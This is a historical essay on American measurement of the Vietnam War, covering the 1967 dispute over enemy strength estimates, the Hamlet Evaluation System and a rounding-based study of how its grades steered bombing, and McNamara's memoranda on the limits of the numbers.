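In September, George Carver, the CIA director's special assistant for Vietnam, took a team that included Adams to Saigon to settle the matter. He cabled Helms that Westmoreland had evidently given "instructions tantamount to direct order" to keep the total below 300,000. Robert Komer, who ran the American pacification programme, told Carver that including a number for the militia would produce "a politically unacceptable total over 400,000". According to Allen, Komer also said over dinner that the true figure was irrelevant.

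After three days of argument, Carver gave way. The two sides agreed on a military total of 249,000, a separate figure of 85,000 for political cadres, and no number for the militia. Adams and Komer later said that Helms had ordered Carver by cable to settle. Carver denied it, and Helms said he had no memory of such a cable. Helms did recall that he had wanted agreed figures and that it "didn't mean a damn" what they were.

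Officials still worried about the press after the agreement. In October Ellsworth Bunker, the American ambassador in Saigon, warned the White House that the effect would be "devastating" if word leaked that statistics showed the enemy was stronger than ever. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told President Johnson that reporters would seize on the earlier underestimate.

Officials had some reason to expect a misunderstanding, since finding 100,000 people whom nobody had counted before does not mean the enemy has grown by 100,000. They could have recalculated the totals for earlier years on the same basis and explained the change, but instead they changed whom the total covered.

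### What the estimate counted

The intelligence agencies issued the estimate on 13 November 1967. An archive has filed the declassified text under a misleading title, as the CIA's *Bomb Damage Inflicted on North Vietnam through Fighting in South Vietnam* (1967), though its subject is the strength of the communist forces. It contains these figures:

| Group | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| Regular troops | about 118,000 |
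| Support troops | at least 35,000 to 40,000 |
| Guerrillas | 70,000 to 90,000 |
| Political cadres | about 75,000 to 85,000 |
| Village militia and similar groups | no estimate |

Ford adds the regular troops to the guerrillas and gets at most 208,000, which he describes as substantially less than the total agreed in Saigon. Including the support troops raises the upper figure to 248,000, almost exactly the Saigon total. Adding the political cadres brings it to 333,000, and adding MACV's own draft figure of 120,000 for the militia brings it to 453,000. The total can therefore more than double depending on which groups are counted.

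The previous year's estimate had put enemy strength at 285,000 to 305,000 troops. A reader comparing the two headline totals would have seen a drop of nearly 100,000. The drafters explained that their categories had changed and that they had previously underestimated every group except the regular troops. They also wrote that the enemy's full strength was considerably greater than the military figure. Ford thinks that such warnings, deep in the text, could not carry as much weight with readers as the hard numbers at the front.

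Four days before the draft's release, Adams attacked it in a CIA memorandum, *Comments on the Current Drafts of the Introductory Note and Text* (1967). He wrote that the enemy probably had "something over half a million" people and that the draft encouraged self-delusion. He saw no analytical reason to leave out MACV's militia figures, which he thought were probably as good as the other numbers.

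Adams disputed the number of guerrillas as well as the definitions. Viet Cong documents from early 1966 put the number at 170,000 to 180,000, which the drafters thought was almost certainly exaggerated. If 170,000 was right, a fall to between 70,000 and 90,000 meant that the guerrillas had lost 47 to 59 per cent of their strength, while the population under Viet Cong control had fallen by only 31 per cent over about the same period. Adams wanted the upper limit raised to at least 120,000. The comparison gives his argument some support, but guerrilla numbers could have fallen faster than the population because many guerrillas died and others moved into regular units.

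The CIA later answered Adams's complaints about his treatment by listing the conferences and drafting sessions where he had argued his case. He had been heard, but the agreement in Saigon had already settled the main point.

### The case for leaving out the militia

MACV had reasonable grounds for its position. The CIA text describes the militia as largely unarmed and only partly trained people of all ages, many of them women, who did not leave their home areas. Counting a teenage lookout the same as a North Vietnamese infantryman would exaggerate the enemy's ability to attack. The militia were also hard to count. R. Jack Smith, who headed the CIA's analysts, defended the agreement by saying that the evidence for the higher figure was "spongy".

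These are good reasons for listing the militia separately and giving a wide range, but they don't justify leaving the number blank. The drafters noted in the same description that the militia impeded allied sweeps and inflicted casualties on allied troops.

Leaving the militia out of the enemy total also made it inconsistent with the body count. If American troops attacked a village and killed 100 of its defenders, 40 of them militia, the unit would report 100 enemy dead, and an analyst would subtract all 100 from a force that had never included the 40. If this happened often enough, the enemy would seem to be disappearing while still fighting. In March 1968 General DePuy told a group of presidential advisers that the enemy had suffered a crushing defeat. Arthur Goldberg, a diplomat in the group, asked him, "Who, then, are we fighting?" after comparing the claimed losses with the official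 strength, which together implied that hardly any enemy troops remained.

The total was an invalid measure of what attrition had to wear down because headquarters had decided to leave the militia out of its definition of "enemy". It would have been invalid even if every soldier in the field had reported truthfully. The omission also resembles the early steps of Yankelovich's account. The militia were hard to count, so the estimate gave no number for them, and anyone who added up the figures in effect counted them as zero.

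MACV announced, over the CIA's objections, that enemy strength had fallen from 285,000 to 242,000. On 21 November Westmoreland told the National Press Club that the enemy's forces were steadily declining.

### The Tet Offensive as a test of the figures

On 30 January 1968, during the Tet lunar new year holiday, communist forces began attacks across South Vietnam. Within two days they had struck 39 of the 44 provincial capitals and Saigon, where they entered the grounds of the American embassy. The attacks disproved the November estimate's forecast of an enemy reduced to a long war of attrition, fought at "greatly reduced levels".

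The Tet offensive did not prove that Adams's total was right. Irregulars played a large part in it, which counts against MACV's claim that they had little military importance. But the units that attacked Saigon included 11 Viet Cong local force battalions, which both sides of the dispute had always counted as regular troops. An enemy of either 250,000 or 500,000 could have surprised the Americans by concentrating its attacks. Carver argued that the enemy's failure to follow up showed that the agreed figures were about right, but heavy losses could have stopped an army of either size.

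Believing that the enemy was larger did not help analysts foresee the attack either. Most CIA analysts who worked on Vietnam still thought MACV's total was much too low, yet headquarters expected the enemy to continue fighting a long war. A small group of analysts at the CIA's Saigon station came closest. They read captured documents and prisoner interrogations for signs of the enemy's intentions, and in December they warned of an all-out offensive. Carver forwarded their main warning to the White House but noted that it was not the agency's considered view.

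General Weyand, who had paid little attention to his division's body count, commanded the forces around Saigon by early 1968. He studied enemy radio traffic and believed that MACV underestimated the local Viet Cong. He persuaded Westmoreland to bring some units back towards the capital, and Ford thinks these moves helped save the city from disaster.

The low figures may still have contributed to the surprise. An official inquiry after Tet concluded that estimates of enemy losses, infiltration and recruitment, along with reports of low morale and repeated defeats, had "degraded our image of the enemy".

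### Westmoreland's suit against CBS

Adams published his charges in *Harper's* magazine in 1975. In 1982 CBS broadcast a documentary, *The Uncounted Enemy*, which accused Westmoreland's command of conspiring to understate enemy strength. Westmoreland sued for libel, and the trial opened in October 1984. The historian Edwin Moïse says the trial brought out a huge amount of information about American intelligence in the war.

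Westmoreland's former intelligence officers gave some of the most damaging testimony. Hawkins and General Joseph McChristian, who had headed MACV intelligence until mid-1967, supported the claim that politics had kept the total down. Westmoreland withdrew the suit in February 1985, shortly before it was due to go to the jury, which therefore never decided whether he had deceived anyone. CBS paid him nothing and did not retract the programme, but it said it had never meant to call him unpatriotic or disloyal.

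There is evidence that MACV did more than choose a debatable definition. Colonel Daniel Graham, who had defended its total in Saigon, later told Allen that "of course" he had not believed it. If Graham and Hawkins both thought the figure was false when MACV sent it to Washington, it was a corrupted report as well as an invalid measure, though the corruption began at headquarters. Much of this evidence comes from men's memories years later, but Carver's cables from September 1967 describe the same limit of 300,000.

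The evidence that MACV hid the higher figures from its superiors is weaker. Abrams sent his warning about an enemy total of more than 420,000 to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Rostow discussed the earlier underestimate with the President. Newspaper readers in November 1967, however, learned only that the enemy had lost 43,000 men.

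## The Hamlet Evaluation System and the bombing it guided

American officials built the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) to track pacification. It scored the security and development of South Vietnam's hamlets, the small settlements that made up its villages. Travis (1990), in *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968*, discusses HES alongside the order of battle, the reporting system for attrition.

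The HES was a serious attempt to measure more than killing, with forms that covered schools, clinics and local government as well as attacks. From 1970 air planners used its scores to help decide where to bomb. Decades later, two economists used this link between scores and bombing to estimate the bombing's effects.

### Letter grades from district advisers

The American mission in Saigon started the system in January 1967 at McNamara's request. Every month, the American officer advising each South Vietnamese district chief graded every hamlet in the district from A, the most pacified, to E. He gave separate grades on 18 indicators, including Viet Cong attacks, local defence, medical services and education. He also answered questions about problems such as corrupt officials and bad drinking water. Provincial advisers reviewed the forms and sent them to Saigon, where a computer compiled them.

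*Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) tested this version for the Army. Starting in August 1967, the researchers interviewed advisers in 40 districts. In 28 of these, students from Saigon University also questioned 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials, and the researchers used the answers to grade 106 hamlets by the HES criteria. They had no independent measure of how pacified a hamlet was, so they tested whether different observers agreed.

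The table gives the correlations between the advisers' grades and grades from other sources. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of grades rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| Source compared with the adviser | All indicators | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 0.07 | not calculated | not calculated |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
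| The researchers' own judgement | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

The researchers concluded that the HES was basically sound for following the whole country or a district, and they called its security grades highly reliable, but their figures support a more modest conclusion. A correlation of 0.53 suggests that the observers were noticing some of the same things, though they could still disagree considerably about any one hamlet. The advisers' overall grades came within one letter of the villagers' in 69 per cent of hamlets, compared with 67 per cent expected by chance.

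Low agreement doesn't prove that the advisers were wrong, because the villagers' answers covered only 16 of the 35 topics on the form and every set of grades contained errors. The researchers also left out hamlets graded E or controlled by the Viet Cong because interviewing there was too dangerous, so the test provides no evidence about the grades of the least secure places.

Advisers had trouble seeing such places too. Most advisers with fewer than 40 hamlets visited at least 80 per cent of them each month, but only one of the six with 80 or more hamlets did. Of the 11 who considered their district insecure, seven visited fewer than 60 per cent, so they often had to grade hamlets from what other people told them. Thirty of the 40 advisers named the Vietnamese district chief as a source, and 22 had no working knowledge of Vietnamese.

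The HES measured far more than the body count did, but it left out villagers' loyalty to the Saigon government, one of the most important intangibles. Some advisers complained that the form had no place to record it.

### From answers to a score

Two studies in 1968 found that the advisers' grades did not always match conditions in the hamlets, so the United States hired a defence consulting firm to design a more objective system. According to *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017), from July 1969 a mainframe computer calculated the grades instead of advisers choosing them. Advisers and their subordinates supplied the data by answering 169 questions about each hamlet, some every month and the rest every quarter. They collected the answers with South Vietnamese officials, who visited hamlets and interviewed residents.

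The designers sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group, the computer began by giving a hamlet a probability of 0.2 of being in each of the five classes from A to E. It then applied Bayes's rule, a formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. A table for each question gave the probability of each possible answer in an A hamlet, a B hamlet and so on. An answer that was more common in secure hamlets raised the probability that the hamlet being rated was secure.

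Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adviser reports no attacks, and that this answer has a probability of 0.9 in an A hamlet, 0.7 in a B, 0.5 in a C, 0.3 in a D and 0.1 in an E. The computer multiplies each starting probability by the matching number and rescales the results to add up to one. The probability that the hamlet is an A is now 0.36, compared with 0.28 for a B, 0.20 for a C, 0.12 for a D and 0.04 for an E.

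The computer then turned the probabilities into a score between 1, very insecure, and 5, very secure. An A was worth five points, a B four, and so on down to one point for an E, and the score was the average weighted by the probabilities:

(5 × 0.36) + (4 × 0.28) + (3 × 0.20) + (2 × 0.12) + (1 × 0.04) = 3.80

The score would have been 3 before the adviser answered. A second question with the same probabilities and an equally reassuring answer would raise the score to about 4.2.

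The computer scored each group of questions and rounded the result to the nearest whole number. It then combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, until a single grade remained. When it combined two scores, it averaged them and rounded down.

The computer applied a sound rule, but the probabilities in its tables were partly guesses. For one group of questions, the designers got them by surveying military field officers, whose answers varied widely. They threw out the most extreme answers and averaged the rest. An earlier version of the economists' study, Dell and Querubin's *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2016), adds that the officers' probabilities often did not sum to one, as probabilities must.

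The new system did make cheating harder. The tables were secret, so an adviser who wanted a better grade could not calculate which answers would produce it. He could still guess that reporting fewer attacks would help.

### Two nearly identical hamlets

Suppose the final grade depended on only two groups of questions. One hamlet scores 4.70 and 4.49, which the computer rounds to 5 and 4. The rounded scores average 4.5, which it rounds down to 4, so the hamlet gets a B. A second hamlet scores 4.70 and 4.50. The computer rounds both scores to 5, so the hamlet gets an A. A difference of a hundredth of a point on one score has changed the grade by a whole letter.

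Rounding could rank two hamlets in the wrong order. A hamlet with scores of 4.90 and 4.49 would get a B, while one with 4.50 and 4.50 would get an A despite its lower average.

The computer never printed or stored the unrounded scores, and military planners received only the final grade for each hamlet. A planner who saw a B could not have known how close the hamlet had come to an A.

### How the grade affected bombing

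When air planners allocated each week's bombing missions, they considered a hamlet's grade along with enemy movements, the position of friendly troops and the aims of the regional command. But more than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to fresh intelligence, and commanders planned most of these in advance to fill a quota. Before 1968, a planner had to answer a detailed set of questions to assign an aircraft to a target. The military shortened this process as the air war grew so that planners could allocate more missions.

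Comparing bombed hamlets with others would not show the effect of bombing, because planners chose to bomb places where they thought the enemy was strong. Dell and Querubin avoided this problem by using the rounding of the scores. They found the advisers' answers on data tapes that had survived because of a subpoena in a lawsuit involving IBM. They found the probability tables in uncatalogued papers at an Army base. With these they recalculated the unrounded scores, which planners had never seen.

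They could then compare hamlets just below a threshold with hamlets just above it. The two groups had been very similar beforehand, including in the bombing and insurgent attacks they had suffered. Since nobody could have aimed for one side of a threshold, rounding gave some hamlets a worse grade almost at random. Any later difference between the groups was therefore probably due to the grade.

The main comparison included each of about 12,200 hamlets once, when it first came near a threshold between grades. In the following quarter, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for those just above it, against an average of 28 per cent. At the threshold between A and B, the chance of a strike in any month was about 5 per cent for hamlets just above and about 10 per cent for those just below.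 Between D and E, it rose from about 55 to nearly 75 per cent, though few hamlets were near that threshold. There was no jump between C and D.

Two checks suggest that the grade affected bombing and little else. In 1969 the computer produced scores but nobody distributed them, and a hamlet's falling below a threshold that year had no effect on later bombing. After distribution began, a lower grade did not lead to more ground troops, naval attacks or development teams in the next quarter. The strike records do not separate bombs from shells, but the economists think aircraft account for most of the difference.

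### What the bombing did to the hamlets

The economists estimated the effects of bombing in general from the extra bombing that rounding caused. The table shows their estimates for a hamlet that went from no strikes to the average, which was strikes in 26 per cent of the months before the Americans withdrew.

| Outcome | Average in the sample | Estimated change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
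| Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | 25% | +25 |
| Armed Viet Cong in the hamlet | 19% | +15 |
| Viet Cong attack in a given month | 16% | +9 |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 |
| All village committee posts filled | 84% | −21 |
| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 |
| Households active in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 |

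Some American strategists had expected the opposite. General DePuy wanted "more bombs, more shells, more napalm", and Walt Rostow thought that a ruthless show of power would persuade peasants that the government would win. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that bombing the countryside would drive people into the cities, where the insurgents could not easily reach them. The economists found no sign of an exodus on that scale.

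The guerrilla squads were made up of part-time fighters from the village itself, so bombing could not have increased their number just by moving full-time Viet Cong units from one place to another. Dell and Querubin also found little evidence that bombing one village made neighbouring villages safer.

They think the most likely explanation is that bombs hit civilians and turned the survivors against the government. One common type of bomber could be expected to drop half its bombs more than 447 feet from the target, and few people could tell a part-time guerrilla from a farmer. Damage to livelihoods may also have played a part, but the economic effects were weaker and slower to appear.

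The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. For guerrilla squads, the published margin of error is consistent with an increase of about 5 to 49 percentage points. The estimates for attacks and civic groups fall just short of statistical significance. The study also measures the effects only of strikes that depended on the hamlet's grade. Planners with detailed intelligence about an important target would have bombed it whatever the grade, and those strikes may have had different effects.

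Most of the outcomes also come from the HES itself, and advisers might have slanted their answers. An adviser might have reported more Viet Cong activity after a strike to justify the bombing, or less to show that it had worked. The economists therefore checked other records. In surveys by Vietnamese interviewers, people in hamlets just below a threshold reported more Viet Cong terrorism and thought less of the police. Military records showed more American ground operations afterward in heavily bombed areas. South Vietnamese officials continued the HES after the Americans left, and their data for the next year showed similar effects. American advisers are therefore unlikely to have produced the whole result through biased reporting.

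### How low scores and bombing reinforced each other

The effect of a single rounding lasted well beyond the next quarter. From then until the American withdrawal, the share of months with strikes was 4.4 percentage points higher for a hamlet that had fallen just below a threshold than for one just above it.

Of the two hamlets that differed by a hundredth of a point, the B hamlet is more likely to be bombed. Suppose a strike kills a farmer there, his brother joins the guerrillas, and the tax collector stops coming. At the end of the quarter, the adviser truthfully reports more Viet Cong activity and a weaker local government. The computer gives the hamlet a lower score, which makes another strike more likely. After a year, the hamlet may be much less secure than its neighbour, although the two began almost the same.

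A hamlet's grade could be a fair summary of conditions there and still mislead a planner about what to do. If the grade showed the hamlet slipping towards the Viet Cong, that looked like a reason to bomb it, but the grade didn't show that earlier bombing had helped cause the decline. To learn that, the planner needed somebody who knew the hamlet, or an analyst who compared bombed hamlets with similar ones that had not been bombed. This problem differs from the padded body counts because nobody has to lie, and from Goodhart's law because nobody has to try to improve the score.

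It is not known how heavily individual planners relied on the grade. But a difference of a hundredth of a point affected where the bombs fell, which would not have happened if planners had known from other information which hamlets were dangerous.

### The Marines and the Army

In a second comparison, Dell and Querubin tested whether a different strategy did better. The Marine Corps commanded the northernmost of South Vietnam's four military regions, and the Army commanded the region to its south. Marine commanders placed small units in communities, worked with local security forces, and built schools and clinics. Army commanders relied more on large operations and heavy firepower.

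The economists compared 302 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary. On the Marine side, armed Viet Cong were 56 percentage points less likely to be present in a hamlet and 48 points less likely to attack it. Hamlets there were also more likely to have good schooling and health care. But the economists found no clear difference in the Viet Cong's political organisation, in local administration or in civic life.

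Opinion surveys showed the same pattern. People in the Marine region were 16 points more likely to say they liked Americans and 38 points more likely to call the American presence beneficial. Too few surveys came from near the boundary, so these figures compare places up to 100 kilometres from it.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on bombing. Rounding sorted thousands of hamlets almost at random, but only one boundary separated the Marines from the Army, and it followed older provincial borders. The areas on either side had similar levels of Viet Cong attacks before the Marines arrived, and soldiers in the two services had similar test scores. But the Marine side had more roads in colonial times. Marine officers could also stay in combat for a year, while Army officers usually had only six months.

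The timing also complicates the comparison. The Army took command of the northern region in March 1970, though the last Marines did not leave until April 1971. The detailed HES answers began in July 1969, so more than half of the period they cover in this comparison came after the change of command. The opinion surveys began in the month of the change. The results might reflect lasting benefits of the Marines' earlier work, but they are not a clean comparison of two strategies operating at the same time.

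A separate comparison by the historian Austin Long supports the claim that the Army and the Marines fought differently. In 1967 Army units replaced Marines in several districts. Long found that the Army fired 88 per cent of its artillery rounds there at general areas rather than specific targets, and that the fighting produced refugees five times faster than before.

### How far the scores could be trusted

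*Computing Counterinsurgency* (Feichtinger, 2022) describes the HES as already highly controversial at the time. *New Directions* (Hunt) reports that the Nixon White House considered the system's findings vague and ambiguous, and knew that people were sceptical of official claims based on them.

One complaint was adviser turnover. Of the 40 advisers Pool and colleagues studied, 18 had been in their district for three months or less. Advisers changed the most ratings early and midway through their tours, so a hamlet's grade could rise or fall because a new officer saw it differently. The researchers proposed that advisers put an asterisk beside a grade when only their opinion had changed. Without the asterisk, an official in Saigon could mistake the change for progress or decline in the hamlet.

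Changes to the system could have the same effect. The US National Archives keeps the records in separate files for 1967 to 1969, 1969 to 1971 and 1971 to 1974. Between 1970 and 1971, the designers gave economic questions less weight in the overall score, so grades from the two years were not fully comparable.

Critics also said that advisers felt pressure to show progress. David Donovan, who watched officers collect the data during his tour, wrote in a memoir that overworked advisers did the job hastily or left it to subordinates, and that they raised the ratings over time. The evidence on inflation is mixed. Pool and colleagues found no tendency for ratings to rise over an adviser's tour, but the average HES rating was more than one letter higher than their own in seven of 28 districts and more than one letter lower in only one. Dell and Querubin point out that scores tended to fall during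 the years they studied, which would be odd if everyone had been faking improvement, though the falling scores could still have been too high.

Another objection was that averages hid local differences. A hamlet with nine A's and nine E's on its 18 indicators would average a C, the same as a hamlet with 18 C's. But the first might have a good clinic and a Viet Cong tax collector, and would need different help from the second. Advisers also noted that some hamlets were so large that one end was much safer than the other. Provincial and national averages hid even more of these differences.

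Other scholars have found the data more useful. The political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher used the HES to study violence hamlet by hamlet, as an unusually detailed record of who controlled which settlement. In 2011 Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Kalyvas published a study of the September 1969 bombing, which found that Viet Cong activity rose in the following months. Dell and Querubin doubt the method because it used insurgent activity in July and August to predict where bombs fell in September, and that earlier activity could have led to later activity without any bombing. Their own design avoids this problem and their results support the same conclusion, but both studies rely heavily on the HES, so they are not fully independent.

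The critics and the scholars can both be right, because they are judging different uses of the data. A scholar comparing thousands of hamlets can tolerate many mistakes, since errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out, but they don't cancel out for a planner deciding whether to bomb one hamlet. Scholars can also go back to the answers to individual questions, whereas planners had only a rounded letter grade. Daddis likewise blames the officials who relied on summary statistics without asking what they meant for policy, rather than a lack of effort by the people who collected the data.

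### Connable's case for contextual assessment

Ben Connable, a former Marine intelligence officer, took this criticism further in *Embracing the Fog of War* (RAND Corporation, 2012). He argued that a headquarters cannot measure a counterinsurgency by collecting the same numbers everywhere and adding them up, because the same number means different things in different places. A month without attacks may mean that the government controls a hamlet, or that the Viet Cong control it so firmly that they have nobody left to attack. A local adviser may know which is true, but if he reports only zero attacks, an analyst in the capital can't tell, even after combining his report with thousands of others.

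On this view, better questions or a faster computer would not have fixed the HES. The revised version had far more questions than the original, but it still reduced the answers to a letter grade before they reached the planner.

Connable proposed contextual assessment, in which commanders at the lowest level write an account of their own area, using whatever numbers make sense there and explaining what they mean. Each higher headquarters adds its own assessment and forwards it with the accounts from below, so that a senior reader can trace a general claim back to the place it came from. In the example of the two hamlets, an adviser could write that the B hamlet had been quiet until a strike killed a farmer, and that several families had since turned against the government. A planner who read this would have reason to hesitate before ordering another strike.

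The main objection is that a national leader still needs a summary. A president can't read accounts of 12,000 hamlets, but he has to decide how many troops to send and how to divide money between regions. He also needs to compare this year with last year, which is hard to do from essays by officers who have since gone home. And an officer who would pad a body count could just as easily write a falsely cheerful report, which might be harder to check.

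Under contextual assessment, each headquarters still writes a summary, and somebody at every level has to decide what to leave out. By the time the accounts reach the president, they may have lost much of the local knowledge that Connable wanted to keep. His proposal is stronger for decisions about particular places. The planner choosing the week's targets had far fewer hamlets to consider than the president did, and he could have asked for the adviser's reasons before sending aircraft.

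An adviser could see that his hamlet had got worse after a strike, but not whether it would have got worse anyway. Dell and Querubin used the numbers to compare it with thousands of other hamlets, which let them answer that question. In 1968, Pool and colleagues had suggested combining numbers with local knowledge by studying five or six hamlets in depth, along with the advisers who graded them, to learn why the grades differed from what other people saw.

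## What McNamara and his analysts knew about the numbers

The evidence on whether McNamara committed the fallacy named after him is mixed, partly because it comes from different years. The best-known stories about his faith in numbers are set between 1962 and 1965, but his most sceptical memoranda date from 1966 and 1967. Many writers assume he committed it because he asked for the hamlet scores himself and his department received MACV's counts of the dead.

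### Three stories about McNamara

Early in 1962 McNamara was listing things to measure so he could follow the war scientifically. Edward Lansdale, an Air Force brigadier general with long experience of insurgencies in Asia, told him that he had left out an "x-factor". McNamara pencilled it in and asked what it was. When Lansdale said it was how ordinary people in the Vietnamese countryside felt, McNamara erased it and said sarcastically that it couldn't be measured.

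Rufus Phillips, who had served under Lansdale in Vietnam, told this story in his 2008 memoir *Why Vietnam Matters*, 46 years after the event. Only two men take part in it, so Phillips probably heard it from Lansdale. The gist is plausible, but the pencil and the sarcasm may have been added in retelling.

The other two stories come from David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972). In 1964 Desmond FitzGerald, a senior CIA official, was briefing McNamara on Vietnam every week. After McNamara had pressed him for more and more figures, FitzGerald told him that most of the statistics were meaningless and that the Americans would have a much harder time than they thought. McNamara nodded curtly and never asked him for another briefing.

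In 1965 McNamara visited the Marines at Danang, on the northern coast of South Vietnam. A colonel began to explain the local situation on a model of the terrain, and McNamara interrupted to restate it in numbers. The colonel immediately switched to percentages for the rest of his briefing. Jack Raymond of The New York Times started laughing and had to leave the tent. Later that day Raymond tried to talk to McNamara about how tough things were around Danang, but McNamara wanted to talk about the colonel, whom he called one of the finest officers he had ever met.

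Halberstam had reported on the war for the same newspaper and was hostile to McNamara, whom he called "a fool" in the book. His Danang story is the best supported of the three because he names a reporter who was in the tent. FitzGerald had died five years before the book appeared, and McNamara may have had other reasons for ending the briefings.

In his 1995 war memoir *In Retrospect*, written with VanDeMark, McNamara defended counting deaths in a war of attrition. He wrote that nobody can quantify honour or beauty, but that "things you can count, you ought to count". Since his Harvard years he had believed that a manager must monitor a plan and, if it is failing, change either the plan or its objective. The war had no front line to follow, so he looked for other signs of progress, such as captured weapons and traffic on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the enemy's supply route through Laos. He conceded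 that the reports were often misleading.

The rule is sensible, but honour and beauty are easy examples of intangibles. The outcome of the war in Vietnam depended on whether villagers would support the Saigon government, which was also intangible.

### What McNamara told Johnson in 1966

By January 1966 McNamara had estimates that cast doubt on his own policy. He and the Joint Chiefs estimated that the enemy could increase its combat battalions by 50 per cent that year. The larger force would need only 140 tons of supplies a day from the north, no more than 70 per cent of the trail's capacity. On 24 January he warned Johnson that bombing could reduce this flow but not stop it. He still recommended sending about 200,000 more troops and expanding the air war, hoping this would bring Hanoi to negotiate.

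McNamara was gloomier by the autumn. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, dated 14 October 1966, after another visit to Vietnam, he described the number of enemy dead as "the one thing demonstrably going for us". Allowing for exaggeration, he put enemy losses at more than 60,000 a year. But he saw no sign that the enemy's morale was about to break, and he thought the enemy could more than replace the dead. The strategy was not working, even though American troops were killing people at the rate it seemed to require.

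He looked at the bombing of North Vietnam in the same way. American aircraft were flying 12,000 attack sorties a month, three times as many as at the end of 1965. Yet McNamara judged that the roads through North Vietnam and Laos would meet the enemy's needs even if they lost a third of their capacity and the fighting doubled. He thought that the last 1,000 sorties each month, or even the last 5,000, no longer had a significant effect on the war. The United States lost about four men and aircraft and spent $20 million for every 1,000 sorties, so it was losing about 20 men and spending $100 million a month on those 5,000.

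Systems analysis was designed to answer questions like this, about whether one more unit of effort was worthwhile. The number of sorties had tripled, but McNamara compared the sorties with what reached the enemy in the South and saw that the programme was failing.

He also gave great weight to things nobody had counted. He wrote that people in the countryside generally believed that government forces would not stay, that the Viet Cong would punish anyone who cooperated with them, and that officials were corrupt and indifferent to their welfare. These beliefs are very close to what Lansdale is supposed to have asked him to include in 1962. He called the struggle for popular support the "important war" and told Johnson that the United States was no better off in it than before, and possibly worse. He recommended limiting American forces to 470,000, holding the bombing of the North at its current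 level and putting far more effort into pacification.

McNamara was less sceptical about his own remedies. He proposed a barrier of fences, mines and acoustic sensors across the neck of Vietnam and into Laos, at a cost of about $1 billion. He conceded that it might not work well at first, and offered little beyond his own belief to show that it would work later.

In another draft memorandum, dated 17 November 1966, McNamara used figures on enemy losses and replacements to argue that deploying more than 470,000 troops would not wear the enemy down fast enough either.

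His pessimism was unwelcome at the White House. Colonel Robert Ginsburgh, of the National Security Council staff, found the October memorandum "exceedingly and excessively pessimistic", according to *September 19–November 27*, part of the record of the war published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

McNamara sounded more cheerful in public. At a news conference at Johnson's Texas ranch on 5 November 1966, he contrasted the enemy's position with that of some 15 months earlier, when it had been approaching possible victory, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on that day. He had made much the same comparison to Johnson in October, but Johnson had also read that pacification had gone backward and that the enemy was replacing its dead.

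McCann (2017), in *'Killing Is our Business and Business Is Good'*, argues that the language of management gave Congress, the press and the public a false impression of clear progress. McNamara helped to create that impression, but by late 1966 he does not seem to have shared it.

### The memoranda of 1967

In the spring of 1967 Westmoreland asked for another 200,000 troops, which would have raised the American total in Vietnam to 670,000. John McNaughton, one of McNamara's assistant secretaries, drafted a reply, dated 19 May, that went to Johnson under McNamara's name. Its first page included a warning that nobody had checked the data and estimates.

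Westmoreland believed that his forces had reached the crossover point in March. McNamara (1967), in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, used this claim to argue against the request for another 200,000 troops. If Westmoreland was right, American forces could keep the initiative without them. McNamara also argued that North Vietnam could match any American build-up and that the enemy controlled the pace of the fighting. His case therefore held even if Westmoreland was wrong, because sending more troops would probably bring more enemy troops into the field.

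McNamara was similarly careful with several other indicators. Enemy defections had risen from an average of 400 a week in 1966 to more than 1,000 a week for much of early 1967, but he pointed out that very few of the defectors were important. He was less careful with MACV's total of 287,000 enemy fighters, which he repeated although CIA analysts were disputing it that month.

On 23 May the CIA reported that the enemy could probably sustain its overall strength through the coming year. McNamara later accepted that the agency had been right. In his memoir he says Westmoreland's view would have given him little comfort even if it had been correct, because the enemy largely controlled how many casualties it took.

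The May draft recommended sending no more than 30,000 additional troops and concentrating the bombing south of the 20th parallel, on the routes by which men and supplies moved south. McNamara expected the change in bombing to cut the rate of pilot and aircraft losses by more than half. In *McNamara in 67 Harrassed Puzzled*, Osnos, one of the memoir's editors, calls the draft McNamara's first written break with Johnson.

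In another draft on the bombing that year, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara reported that neither the Secretary of the Navy nor the Secretary of the Air Force supported the Joint Chiefs' proposal. Helms made no recommendation, but he said the CIA believed that none of the options would reduce the flow of supplies enough to affect the war in the South.

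Rostow drew a different conclusion from the evidence on infiltration. In August he sent Johnson an intelligence estimate that perhaps 20 per cent of the North Vietnamese who set out through Laos in 1966 had been lost on the way. That came to nearly 10,000 men, on the accepted total of 53,000 infiltrators. In his covering note (Office of the Historian, 1967), he argued that without the bombing there would have been less disease and desertion, and that Hanoi would have tried to send many more men.

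Neither man could settle this with the figures he had. McNamara could show that enough men and supplies were getting through to keep the war going, but not how many more would have come if the bombing had stopped. His conclusion was still the safer guide to policy, because the bombing was meant to stop the enemy from sustaining the war and was not doing so.

In a memorandum of 1 November 1967, McNamara urged Johnson to stop bombing the North without waiting for a promise from Hanoi. *1 November 1967 McNamara at the Breaking Point* (Humble Host, 2017) quotes the historian Edward Drea's account of what followed. Johnson later sent the memorandum to nine advisers, and only Nicholas Katzenbach, the Under Secretary of State, agreed with McNamara about the bombing. McNamara expected Hanoi to respond to a halt by cutting back its military activity, but Johnson doubted it would. Infiltration figures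 could support McNamara's claim that the bombing was failing, but he could not use them to predict how Hanoi would react to a halt.

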